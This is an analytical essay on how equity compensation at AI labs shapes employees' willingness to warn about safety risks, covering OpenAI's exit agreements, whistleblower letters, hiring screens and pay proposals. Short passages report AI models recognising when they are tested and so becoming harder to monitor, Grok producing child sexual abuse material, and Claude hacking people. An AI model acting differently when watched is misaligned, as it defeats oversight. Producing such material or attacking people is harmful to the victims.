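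OpenAI's exit papers are the clearest case of an AI lab using equity itself to keep people quiet. The threat worked because OpenAI still controlled the equity after staff had earned it. If OpenAI had paid them in cash, it could not have taken the money back out of their bank accounts, and would have had to offer new money for their silence. Google could not easily make the same threat over vested shares that an employee had moved to her own broker.

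OpenAI's ban on criticism is older than its equity. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee from 2017 said they had also been under a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no equity to grant or withhold, so protecting a share price was evidently not its original reason for wanting silence. Equity later made the request much harder to refuse.

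### One refusal, and the reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, left in 2024 without signing. He wrote on LessWrong, in a thread simeon_c started to propose compensating him, that the equity he gave up would have been about 85% of his family's net worth. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, estimates that the equity was worth about $2 million. Together, these figures imply that the rest of the family's net worth was around $350,000.

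He had nothing particular to reveal. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so his refusal left him free to give opinions but not to disclose what he had seen inside. An employee who weighed the money against the value of any one warning would almost certainly have signed.

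OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. The day after the report, Altman posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. But he had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019. Altman may have signed the papers without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't settle whether he knew about the provision.

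On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from the ban on criticism and removed the ban from its standard papers. The exceptions were agreements in which each side had promised not to criticise the other. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

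It is much harder to say how many warnings the clause prevented. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that over 500 people may have signed, but this is closer to a count of former staff than of people with concerns to raise. Beth Barnes, who had signed and later led research at the testing nonprofit METR, commented that she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with her work. Even so, she had felt unable to criticise labs openly, and she thought many other researchers had too.

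In the comment, Barnes blames three other pressures. Confidentiality agreements cover nearly everything an insider knows that an outsider doesn't. Labs can informally make life harder for critics, for instance by collaborating less with them or by punishing their friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. All three pressures would remain if labs paid only in cash. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, added that some signers may have felt quite constrained while others may not have noticed the clause.

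Barnes is not typical, since few people who left had sold all their equity. People may also underestimate how strongly money influences them, as the auditors and agents did in the conflict-of-interest experiments. But the clause can't have frightened people who didn't know about it, so 500 is far too high an estimate of how many people it silenced.

The company's release lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning that ban. The employee from 2017 noticed this when they wanted to announce that they were free to speak, and wrote to the personnel department for permission.

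### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made four demands of AI companies in general. Companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They should set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They should let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. And they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

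The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection would not help them much, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They also complained of broad confidentiality agreements, which fits Barnes's account.

The way they signed is informative:

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Working at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
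| Working at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name, but most of the former employees who signed gave their names. Former staff who had kept their units had as much reason as current staff to worry about OpenAI's valuation, but current staff could also lose their jobs and unvested equity. This suggests that signers withheld their names more from fear of dismissal than from fear of a lower share price, though thirteen signers are only weak evidence. The one current employee who signed by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google, whose staff can sell vested shares on the market. Google may also have been a more tolerant employer.

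Kokotajlo, who had kept his freedom to speak, told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to human-level AI, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He was judging the company's conduct and did not reveal a particular test or incident, which his confidentiality agreement would have made risky.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

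Other insiders went to the government. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter became public through the Washington Post and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto said the contracts were illegal because they stopped employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

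The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower payments, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024). Such a waiver would matter particularly to staff with equity. If they respond to rewards as the managers with restricted stock did in the experiment by Rose and colleagues, removing the reward could make them unlikely to report wrongdoing when they otherwise probably would.

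The SEC was a little awkward as a choice of regulator because it protects investors, and these employees were mostly worried about danger to other people. They could complain to it about contracts, but a complaint that a model was unsafe would have needed a connection to securities law.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many times since 2023 staff had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The number of requests would have approximated the number of intended warnings, though only from staff who thought they needed permission. He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. In January 2026 the company published a revised policy on raising concerns, which it describes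 as protecting employees' right to raise issues about AI safety as well as about the law (OpenAI, 2026).

### Critics who moved to a rival

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses the company of betraying the nonprofit mission he helped establish. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Sam Altman a person of "low integrity" in a declaration and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's exit practices (Fortune, 2025).

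By then Markov and Leike both worked at Anthropic. Leike had at first said only "I resigned", but on the day Piper's report appeared, before Altman had disowned the threat to equity, Leike wrote that OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI in 2020, criticised its leadership and gone on to run Anthropic. Fortune (2025) repeats an account from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in which they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting".

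A critic who holds shares in a competitor may gain by damaging her former employer, so equity can encourage warnings as well as suppress them. This financial interest doesn't make the warnings false, and Leike and Markov may have joined Anthropic because they already believed what they later said. A researcher who leaves in protest can replace some of the equity she gives up by joining a rival, unless she thinks every lab is behaving dangerously.

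### Anonymous reports in 2025 and 2026

After that, named critics made up a smaller share of recorded cases. An AIWI review published in April 2026 describes six people at AI and large technology companies who spoke out under their own names, mostly over several years. It also describes sixteen cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, including six involving OpenAI and five involving xAI, Musk's AI company.

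Several of the anonymous reports were more specific than anything in the open letter. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who labelled training data reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Data labellers usually have little or no equity, so they probably stayed anonymous more to stay employed than to protect shares.

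Anonymity protects a job and unvested equity but not the value of vested shares, so its popularity is further evidence that insiders feared dismissal more than a lower valuation. They had some reason to fear dismissal. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked particular news stories.

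Of the six named people, only Kokotajlo had worked at a private AI lab. The others came from Facebook, Microsoft, Tesla and Google, all publicly traded. This is consistent with illiquid equity keeping people quiet, but those companies are also far larger and older, so they have had many more employees who might speak out. All six tried internal channels first. Three later founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one kept his job. Lukasz Krupski of Tesla won two legal cases but was still out of work.

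Google's two entries on the list have little to do with catastrophic risk. Jack Poulson resigned over a censored search engine for China. Google's managers blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru, who led research on AI ethics, and she says the company then dismissed her. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, is a closer match because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. During his decade there, he must have accumulated a lot of Google stock that he was free to sell.

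### Talking down one's own shares

In July 2026, the day after he left OpenAI, Andrew Ho posted that the frontier labs were overvalued. He advised former colleagues to sell in any tender offer open to them, because the price might well halve after a listing. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a huge part of his wealth, which he could not sell until a lock-up after the listing had ended.

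Ho was talking about money, not safety, but his case is useful because his financial interest was clear. Fear of a lower share price did not keep him quiet. He had already left, so he had no unvested equity to forfeit, and one person's post was unlikely to change OpenAI's valuation by much. He was also starting a business that would sell data to the labs, so he risked annoying potential customers but could benefit from the attention. He suspected most of his former colleagues avoided thinking about such questions, "which is maybe for the best".

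### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post has had more than 115 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of putting the race between them first, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

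Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he pointed out that he had no vested equity and so had nothing to gain by inflating the company's valuation. He was responding to a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He didn't say how large the forfeited grant was, but given what happened to Anthropic's shares that autumn, two more months of work might have been worth a very large sum.

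He still owned equity in OpenAI, so his warning put some of his own wealth at risk. That equity may also have made it easier to give up his other stake, since someone with savings from a previous lab can better afford to resign on principle than a colleague whose only wealth is a grant about to vest.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he objected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also mentioned that models had become harder to monitor because they often recognise when researchers are testing them. He could make this forecast about the industry without revealing a secret.

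Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said he thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superhuman AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to supervise such systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both.

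If Marks is right about seniority, that counts against the idea that equity makes people complacent, because senior staff generally own the most. They may be worried because they know more, or they may have joined because they were already worried. At a minimum, a large stake doesn't prevent people at Anthropic from saying that their work might end in catastrophe.

But such statements probably carried little risk for them. Anthropic's managers have talked about extinction for years, so an employee who does the same isn't defying anybody or telling investors anything new. None of the named Anthropic staff made the more damaging kind of claim, that the company had hidden a failed safety test.

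Axios contrasts Coxon with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Studies of resignations would predict that people wait for their stock to vest before leaving. Coxon, who did not wait, is a single exception, and he became famous partly for that reason.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Comparing the number of warnings at each lab with how the lab pays can mislead, because a public warning requires someone to notice a danger, decide to speak and find an audience, and outsiders see only the people who did all three. Suppose 100 employees at one lab know of a serious problem and five speak out, while at another lab 20 know and five speak out. The public would see five warnings at each, although staff who knew of the problem were five times as likely to speak at the second lab.

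OpenAI's six anonymous cases and xAI's five are hard to interpret for this reason. AIWI also chose its 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, and journalists look harder for sources at famous companies. A lab might have no public warnings because managers listened and fixed the problems, or because everyone was afraid to speak up.

The people who speak out are a poor guide to those who stay silent. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to remain free to speak, though he had nothing specific in mind to say yet. Coxon had a stake in another lab, and Barnes had sold hers. An employee with ordinary savings, a mortgage and $4 million about to vest may behave quite differently, and if she stays quiet, her silence will go unreported.

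OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 comes closest to an experiment. If the threat to vested equity had been the main reason former staff kept quiet, many should have spoken out once the company withdrew it. Seven signed the open letter in June, and twelve joined the court brief the following April. That is at most 19 people, compared with the 500 or so who may have signed the exit agreement. Most of the others probably had no serious complaint or were still bound by confidentiality. Some may not have trusted the company's promise, since OpenAI still decided who could sell in a tender offer.

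### What a survey or a vesting date could reveal

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government whose authors had heard serious concerns from lab staff in private. Anonymous surveys can also reach people who never speak publicly, and *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites some in which AI employees expressed fear of retaliation. But they may have feared losing a salary, a visa, a reputation or unvested shares, and only fear of losing shares would point to equity as the cause.

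With Coventry University, AIWI has designed a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people have, which channels they know of and what stops them from speaking. To check that respondents work at a lab, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. Both choices are sensible ways to get nervous people to answer, but they make it difficult to relate silence to pay. The staff most afraid of discovery may also decline to take part.

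A survey about equity would need to ask staff how much vested and unvested equity they hold, in broad bands, and whether they have kept a serious safety concern to themselves. Few people would admit to keeping quiet, even anonymously, so social scientists might use a list experiment, which estimates how many have done so without requiring any individual to admit it. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a serious safety concern". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of staff have kept quiet.

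This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. If the researchers then split the sample in two to compare large shareholders with small ones, the margin on the difference would be about 25 points. Detecting any but a very large effect of equity would take many thousands of respondents, more than some of the labs employ.

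Researchers could also compare how often employees raise concerns just before and just after their equity vests, since the vesting date has little to do with how dangerous the models are that week. If employees raise concerns more often just after the date, they were probably waiting for the money. Anthropic's six-month cliff is convenient to study because people who leave in the fifth month have seen much the same things as people who leave in the seventh, but only those who leave in the seventh keep any equity.

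Public warnings are too rare for a comparison between periods to be enough on its own. If 200 people left in each period and 2% typically spoke out, we would expect four warnings per period, and a rise to eight could easily be chance. The labs could make a much better comparison with their own records, since they know when each employee's equity vests and when that employee reported a concern internally. *Call on AI Companies* argues that outsiders can't judge whether internal channels protect anyone unless companies publish their policies and the outcomes of internal reports.

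A jump in reports after a vesting date could also happen with deferred cash, because employees would wait for a cash bonus too. The end of Anthropic's lock-up would help distinguish the effect of owning shares from the effect of waiting for pay. Selling shares removes a person's exposure to the price but doesn't make the company less likely to fire her. If staff with large vested holdings report damaging concerns more often once they can sell, and colleagues with few shares don't, the share price had probably helped keep the large holders quiet.

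## Who joins, who stays and what wealth changes

A lab's norms can change even if nobody there changes their mind. If people who worry about risk leave and less worried people replace them, the staff becomes less cautious on average. Pay could have this effect because it influences who joins and who leaves.

### Who applies when the pay is this high

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said Dario Amodei was concerned that new hires were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. People online mostly laughed at this. According to The Next Web, the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, which makes this an odd complaint from its chief executive.

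Field experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether better pay attracts less public-spirited applicants. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi worked with a Mexican government programme that advertised the same jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted more able applicants who were no less committed to public service. Erika Deserranno varied what applicants in Uganda expected to earn as village health promoters. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited, who took it as a sign that the job did less for the community. The most public-spirited recruits stayed longest and performed best.

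In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues advertised health jobs by stressing either career prospects or service to the community. The career advertisements attracted less public-spirited applicants overall, but the ablest of them were as public-spirited as anyone, and the health service hired those. An employer that can choose among many applicants, as Anthropic can, may therefore be able to undo the effect of high pay. However, the Zambian jobs offered no one a chance of becoming rich.

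Cash pay, like equity, would attract people motivated by money. Fore reports base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, excluding shares, for some software engineers at Anthropic (*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

Equity pay also selects for people who are optimistic about the company, which is one of the reasons Oyer and Schaefer gave for companies granting options. Suppose a lab offers $1 million in shares and a rival offers $1.2 million in cash. A candidate who sees an even chance of the shares tripling or halving values them at $1.75 million and joins the lab. A candidate who sees a 20% chance of tripling and an 80% chance of halving values them at $1 million and joins the rival. If the lab offered $1.3 million in cash instead, it would attract both. But someone who is optimistic about the company may still worry about its technology, since many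 people think AI will be both very profitable and very dangerous.

### An interview question about worthless stock

Anthropic tries to screen for motive. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, all candidates have a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI because it was too dangerous, leaving the stock worthless. Others remember a vaguer question about safety choices that could hurt revenue, which may be because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. *Mission as Management* relays a version from TIME magazine, in which candidates are asked whether they would accept losing the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models it couldn't guarantee were safe.

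Two former employees told Mills that the question was new. Anonymous posts on the workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said there was a culture interview from the start.

Candidates can give the right answer without meaning it, because they don't own the stock yet, nobody can check what they would do, and the press has published the question. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. One writer on Blind admitted that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may therefore screen out candid applicants as well as greedy ones.

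Suppose 60% of otherwise qualified applicants care mainly about the mission and the rest care mainly about money. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second answer the question well, 83% of those who pass are mission-minded. If coaching raises the 30% to 80%, that share falls to 64%, only slightly above the original 60%.

Applicants can also sincerely underestimate how much they would mind losing their shares, which is easy to do before they have any. Still, asking the question shows recruits what the company will expect of them, and the Ugandan experiment suggests that an employer's signals about a job affect who wants it.

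A pledge to give away equity could be a harder test of motives. Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, when about forty people shared the office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had made the pledge. He couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on his answer, so he said yes. A binding pledge would put off people who came for the money, but they could easily agree to a loose one.

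Low pay is a better screen than either, because only people who want something besides money will accept it. Stern's job offers showed that scientists sort themselves this way. Roach and Sauermann later followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into their first jobs in industry. They asked about preferences beforehand, so people could not have adjusted their answers to fit the jobs they ended up with. Those who had wanted to work at a start-up were much more likely to do so, and start-up employees earned about 17% less. The pay gap was widest for the most able. A lab that pays more than everyone else can't use low pay to identify its believers.

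Some employees have put other priorities ahead of money. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, reports that Amodei would not match Meta's offers and said many of his staff were declining them. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta hadn't approached. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its initial offers either.

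But refusing Meta turned out to be very lucrative. An Anthropic stake worth $10 million in the spring of 2025 was probably worth well over $100 million at the listing. Nobody could be sure of that gain beforehand, but anyone who expected even part of it had a selfish reason to stay. Refusals don't always last, either. Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab joined Meta in October 2025 after earlier turning down a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over at least six years (Fortune, 2025), a figure Meta disputes.

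### Whether pay displaces other motives

Payment might also weaken the motives of people who joined for the mission, an effect economists call crowding out. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments on rewards. Typically, the experimenters paid some participants to do something interesting, such as a puzzle, then stopped paying and measured how long they continued by choice. Expected payments reduced that time by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what participants had to do to earn them. At 0.40, the typical paid participant continued for less time than about 66% of the unpaid ones.

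The size of the payment matters. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 test questions. Students who earned nothing for correct answers got about 28 right. Those who earned a few cents per correct answer got 23, and those who earned ten times as much got about 35. Tripling that higher rate made no further difference.

In the most relevant experiment, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 51% said yes. When the interviewers added that every resident would get several thousand francs a year, support fell to 25%, and offering more money changed almost nobody's mind. Apparently, many residents had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty but not in exchange for money.

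A grant of shares could similarly lead employees to weigh caution against their wealth instead of treating it as a duty. But these experiments used cash payments for a particular act, whereas equity rewards the success of the whole company. Nobody seems to have tested whether equity crowds out concern about safety, or does so more than a high salary would. Given the Israeli result, employees with grants worth millions would more likely work very hard on whatever raises the share price than lose motivation.

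### Before and after the money arrives

An employee's shares should give her a reason to stay and keep quiet until she can sell them. Once she has sold, she can afford to live without a salary, so she should be freer to object or resign. If both predictions are right, a lab's staff could look very loyal for years, and then many could leave soon after a lock-up ends.

Retention figures only weakly support the idea that illiquid stock keeps employees from leaving. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic employees hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If stock that staff can't easily sell were the main reason to stay, OpenAI should have kept more people than DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded. But DeepMind had other ways to keep staff, including contracts that, according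 to Fortune (2025), barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, on full salary.

Money helps people leave work altogether. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found in American tax records that single people who inherited around $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the workforce as those who inherited under $25,000. The effect may be weaker for AI researchers, who are younger than most heirs and many of whom love their work.

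To study how going public affects inventors, Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. To avoid comparing strong companies with weak ones, he used stock market swings just after filing, which affect whether a company goes ahead but have little to do with its research. Inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, and citations to those companies' new patents fell by about 40%. The companies also hired new inventors, so going public changed who worked there. Bernstein measured the quality of inventions, not safety or openness, and sudden wealth was only one of several things that changed for the inventors who left.

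OpenAI's share sales let staff cash out repeatedly while the company stayed private, so they should be the best evidence of how wealth affects who stays. Some departures came around the time of a sale. At least seven safety researchers left in the six months after the November 2023 crisis, a period that included the Thrive sale, but the crisis itself was an obvious reason to leave. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September 2024, shortly before another sale.

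Coincidences are also very likely. With eight sales in five years, the three months after each sale cover up to 24 of the 60 months, so someone who resigned on a random date would have up to a 40% chance of appearing to have sold and left. Showing an effect would require knowing who sold, how much they sold and when they resigned, and comparing them with colleagues who couldn't sell.

The October 2025 sale suggests that being free to sell shares may change less than expected. CNBC reported that OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but staff and former staff sold only $6.6 billion, or 64% of the limit. Some may have wanted to delay tax, and others presumably expected the price to rise. Whatever their reasons, people who choose not to sell still have the same financial interest in the company's success.

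Rich employees don't necessarily feel secure, either. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often worry that their good fortune will end. Some researchers expect AI to take over more of their work, which gives them a reason to keep earning while they can.

If people do leave once they are rich, the effect on the lab depends on which ones go. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people at a hypothetical lab are seriously worried about its conduct. Each year 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave, and the lab replaces them with recruits of whom 15% are worried. The worried share falls from 30% to 26% after one year and to 16% after five. The public would hear more warnings from former employees, even as a shrinking share of the lab's staff worried about its conduct.

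Anthropic's listing has not yet tested any of this. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began, but no one has published a count of departures since. The company had planned for the problem. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual, along with a plan to let holders sell some stock in the listing. Staff can't sell any more until 15 December. A wave of resignations before then would be evidence against the theory that people wait for their money before leaving.

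### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the offer price, each would keep about $4 billion and give about $16 billion to charity, for a combined donation of $111 billion. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to donate equity by matching their donations. In early job advertisements, it offered to add three shares for every one donated, up to half of an employee's grant. It later reduced the offer to one share for every one donated, up to a quarter of the grant.

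A founder who pledges to give away shares still owns them until she transfers them, and she can change her mind. The Giving Pledge is a public promise by wealthy people to give away at least half of their fortunes. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, counted 22 signers who had died by 2025 and concluded that only eight had kept the pledge.

If the Anthropic founders keep their giving pledges, a 20% fall in the share price would cost each of them $800 million personally and the causes they support $3.2 billion. The founders might care a great deal about the charitable loss, even though the personal loss would hardly affect how someone with billions lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $3.2 billion would save 640,000 lives, though charities couldn't spend so much so efficiently. Someone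 who takes such sums seriously has a stronger and more respectable reason to protect the share price than a selfish billionaire does.

Matching makes the conflict worse. Under the early terms, an employee with a $1 million grant could donate half and have Anthropic add $1.5 million. She would keep $500,000, and her chosen charities would get $2 million. Her personal stake in the share price would halve, but if she cared about the charities' money as much as her own, her total stake would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million. The conflict disappears only if the charity sells the shares promptly, which it generally can't do while the company is private or a lock-up applies.

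Altruistic shareholders, unlike selfish ones, also care about accidents that harm strangers, so they should be less inclined to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. That helps if they judge the risks correctly, but they could still interpret an ambiguous test result in the way that protects the money they plan to donate.

Donations also give the recipients a conflict of interest. A nonprofit that expects millions from Anthropic's staff has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, which is a particular problem if it evaluates AI labs. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to how many of the newly rich staff belong to, or sympathise with, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many AI safety groups have roots in the same movement.

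The prospect of donations has not silenced everyone in the field, though groups that are holding back criticism would be harder to find. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

In October Anthropic announced a fund of its own. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that the company would commit 5% of its shares to an internal Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. At the offer price, 5% of the shares outstanding after the listing is worth about $56 billion. Anthropic said that about 20% of its shares would then be dedicated to the public good. It had not decided who would benefit, and the critic Gary Marcus accused it of trying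 to win public favour while keeping control. If the fund keeps its shares, its beneficiaries will gain when Anthropic's value rises.

### Former staff and the company's reply

Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, left around August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

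Zarkesh worries that people who believe their company is the most responsible one have a strong moral argument for keeping it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Staff could reason this way even if they had given away all their shares. Zarkesh doesn't blame greed, and he thinks Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. If he is right, better screening for altruism would not help much and might make the problem worse.

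He published the letter a week after the listing. He had been at the company for nearly two years, so he presumably had vested stock, but a lock-up would still have stopped him from selling most of it. His letter is therefore slight evidence against the prediction that people keep quiet until they can sell. Criticism of this general kind didn't obviously hurt the share price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports a close of around $105 on 30 November, 19% above the close on the second day of trading.

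Vendrov's memories suggest that the commercial pressure came before the wealth. At the end of 2022, he found the company pursuing dull uses such as automated customer support, because the revenue would help it raise money for bigger models. Yet the staff were uneasy about luxury. After a sushi chef served dinner at the office, a co-founder wrote that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Even then, not everyone shared the founders' fears. When someone at lunch said they were all there because they worried about human extinction, one of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things.

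Anthropic grew from a few dozen people to more than 5,000, and that growth alone would have changed it. Shortly before the listing, according to Fore, it was advertising about 120 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A company that hires in those proportions will become more commercial however it pays people.

Anthropic rejects the charge. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the listing that an obsession with safety had been in the company's DNA from the start. He has also said he spends a third, perhaps 40%, of his time on keeping the culture good, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

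Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in a public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei listed choices that he said had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and the dispute with the Pentagon. He conceded that Anthropic had handled some things badly, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people. But he argued that a company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, a belief that troubles Zarkesh.

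Choices that involve a commercial sacrifice are better evidence of a company's culture than interview answers are. Mills notes that such a sacrifice is hard to establish in Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, since Claude went to the top of the American app charts afterward. One change on Calvin's list of complaints would be hard to explain as a commercial sacrifice. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards its models need, and the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

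## Pay terms and rules that could reduce the conflict

A lab can choose the form of its employees' pay, when that pay vests and who approves a release. Governments can limit what a lab does to an employee who reports a danger. These measures address different parts of the problem, and some that help with one part make another worse.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, points out that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger at an AI company could lose a great deal of money by doing so. It proposes paying them in cash instead of equity, which would remove their financial reason to interpret an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

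Replacing evaluators' equity with cash would cost a big lab little. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. For 100 evaluators on that pay, the change would take $25 million to $32 million a year in cash, which is negligible next to what Anthropic raised in its listing.

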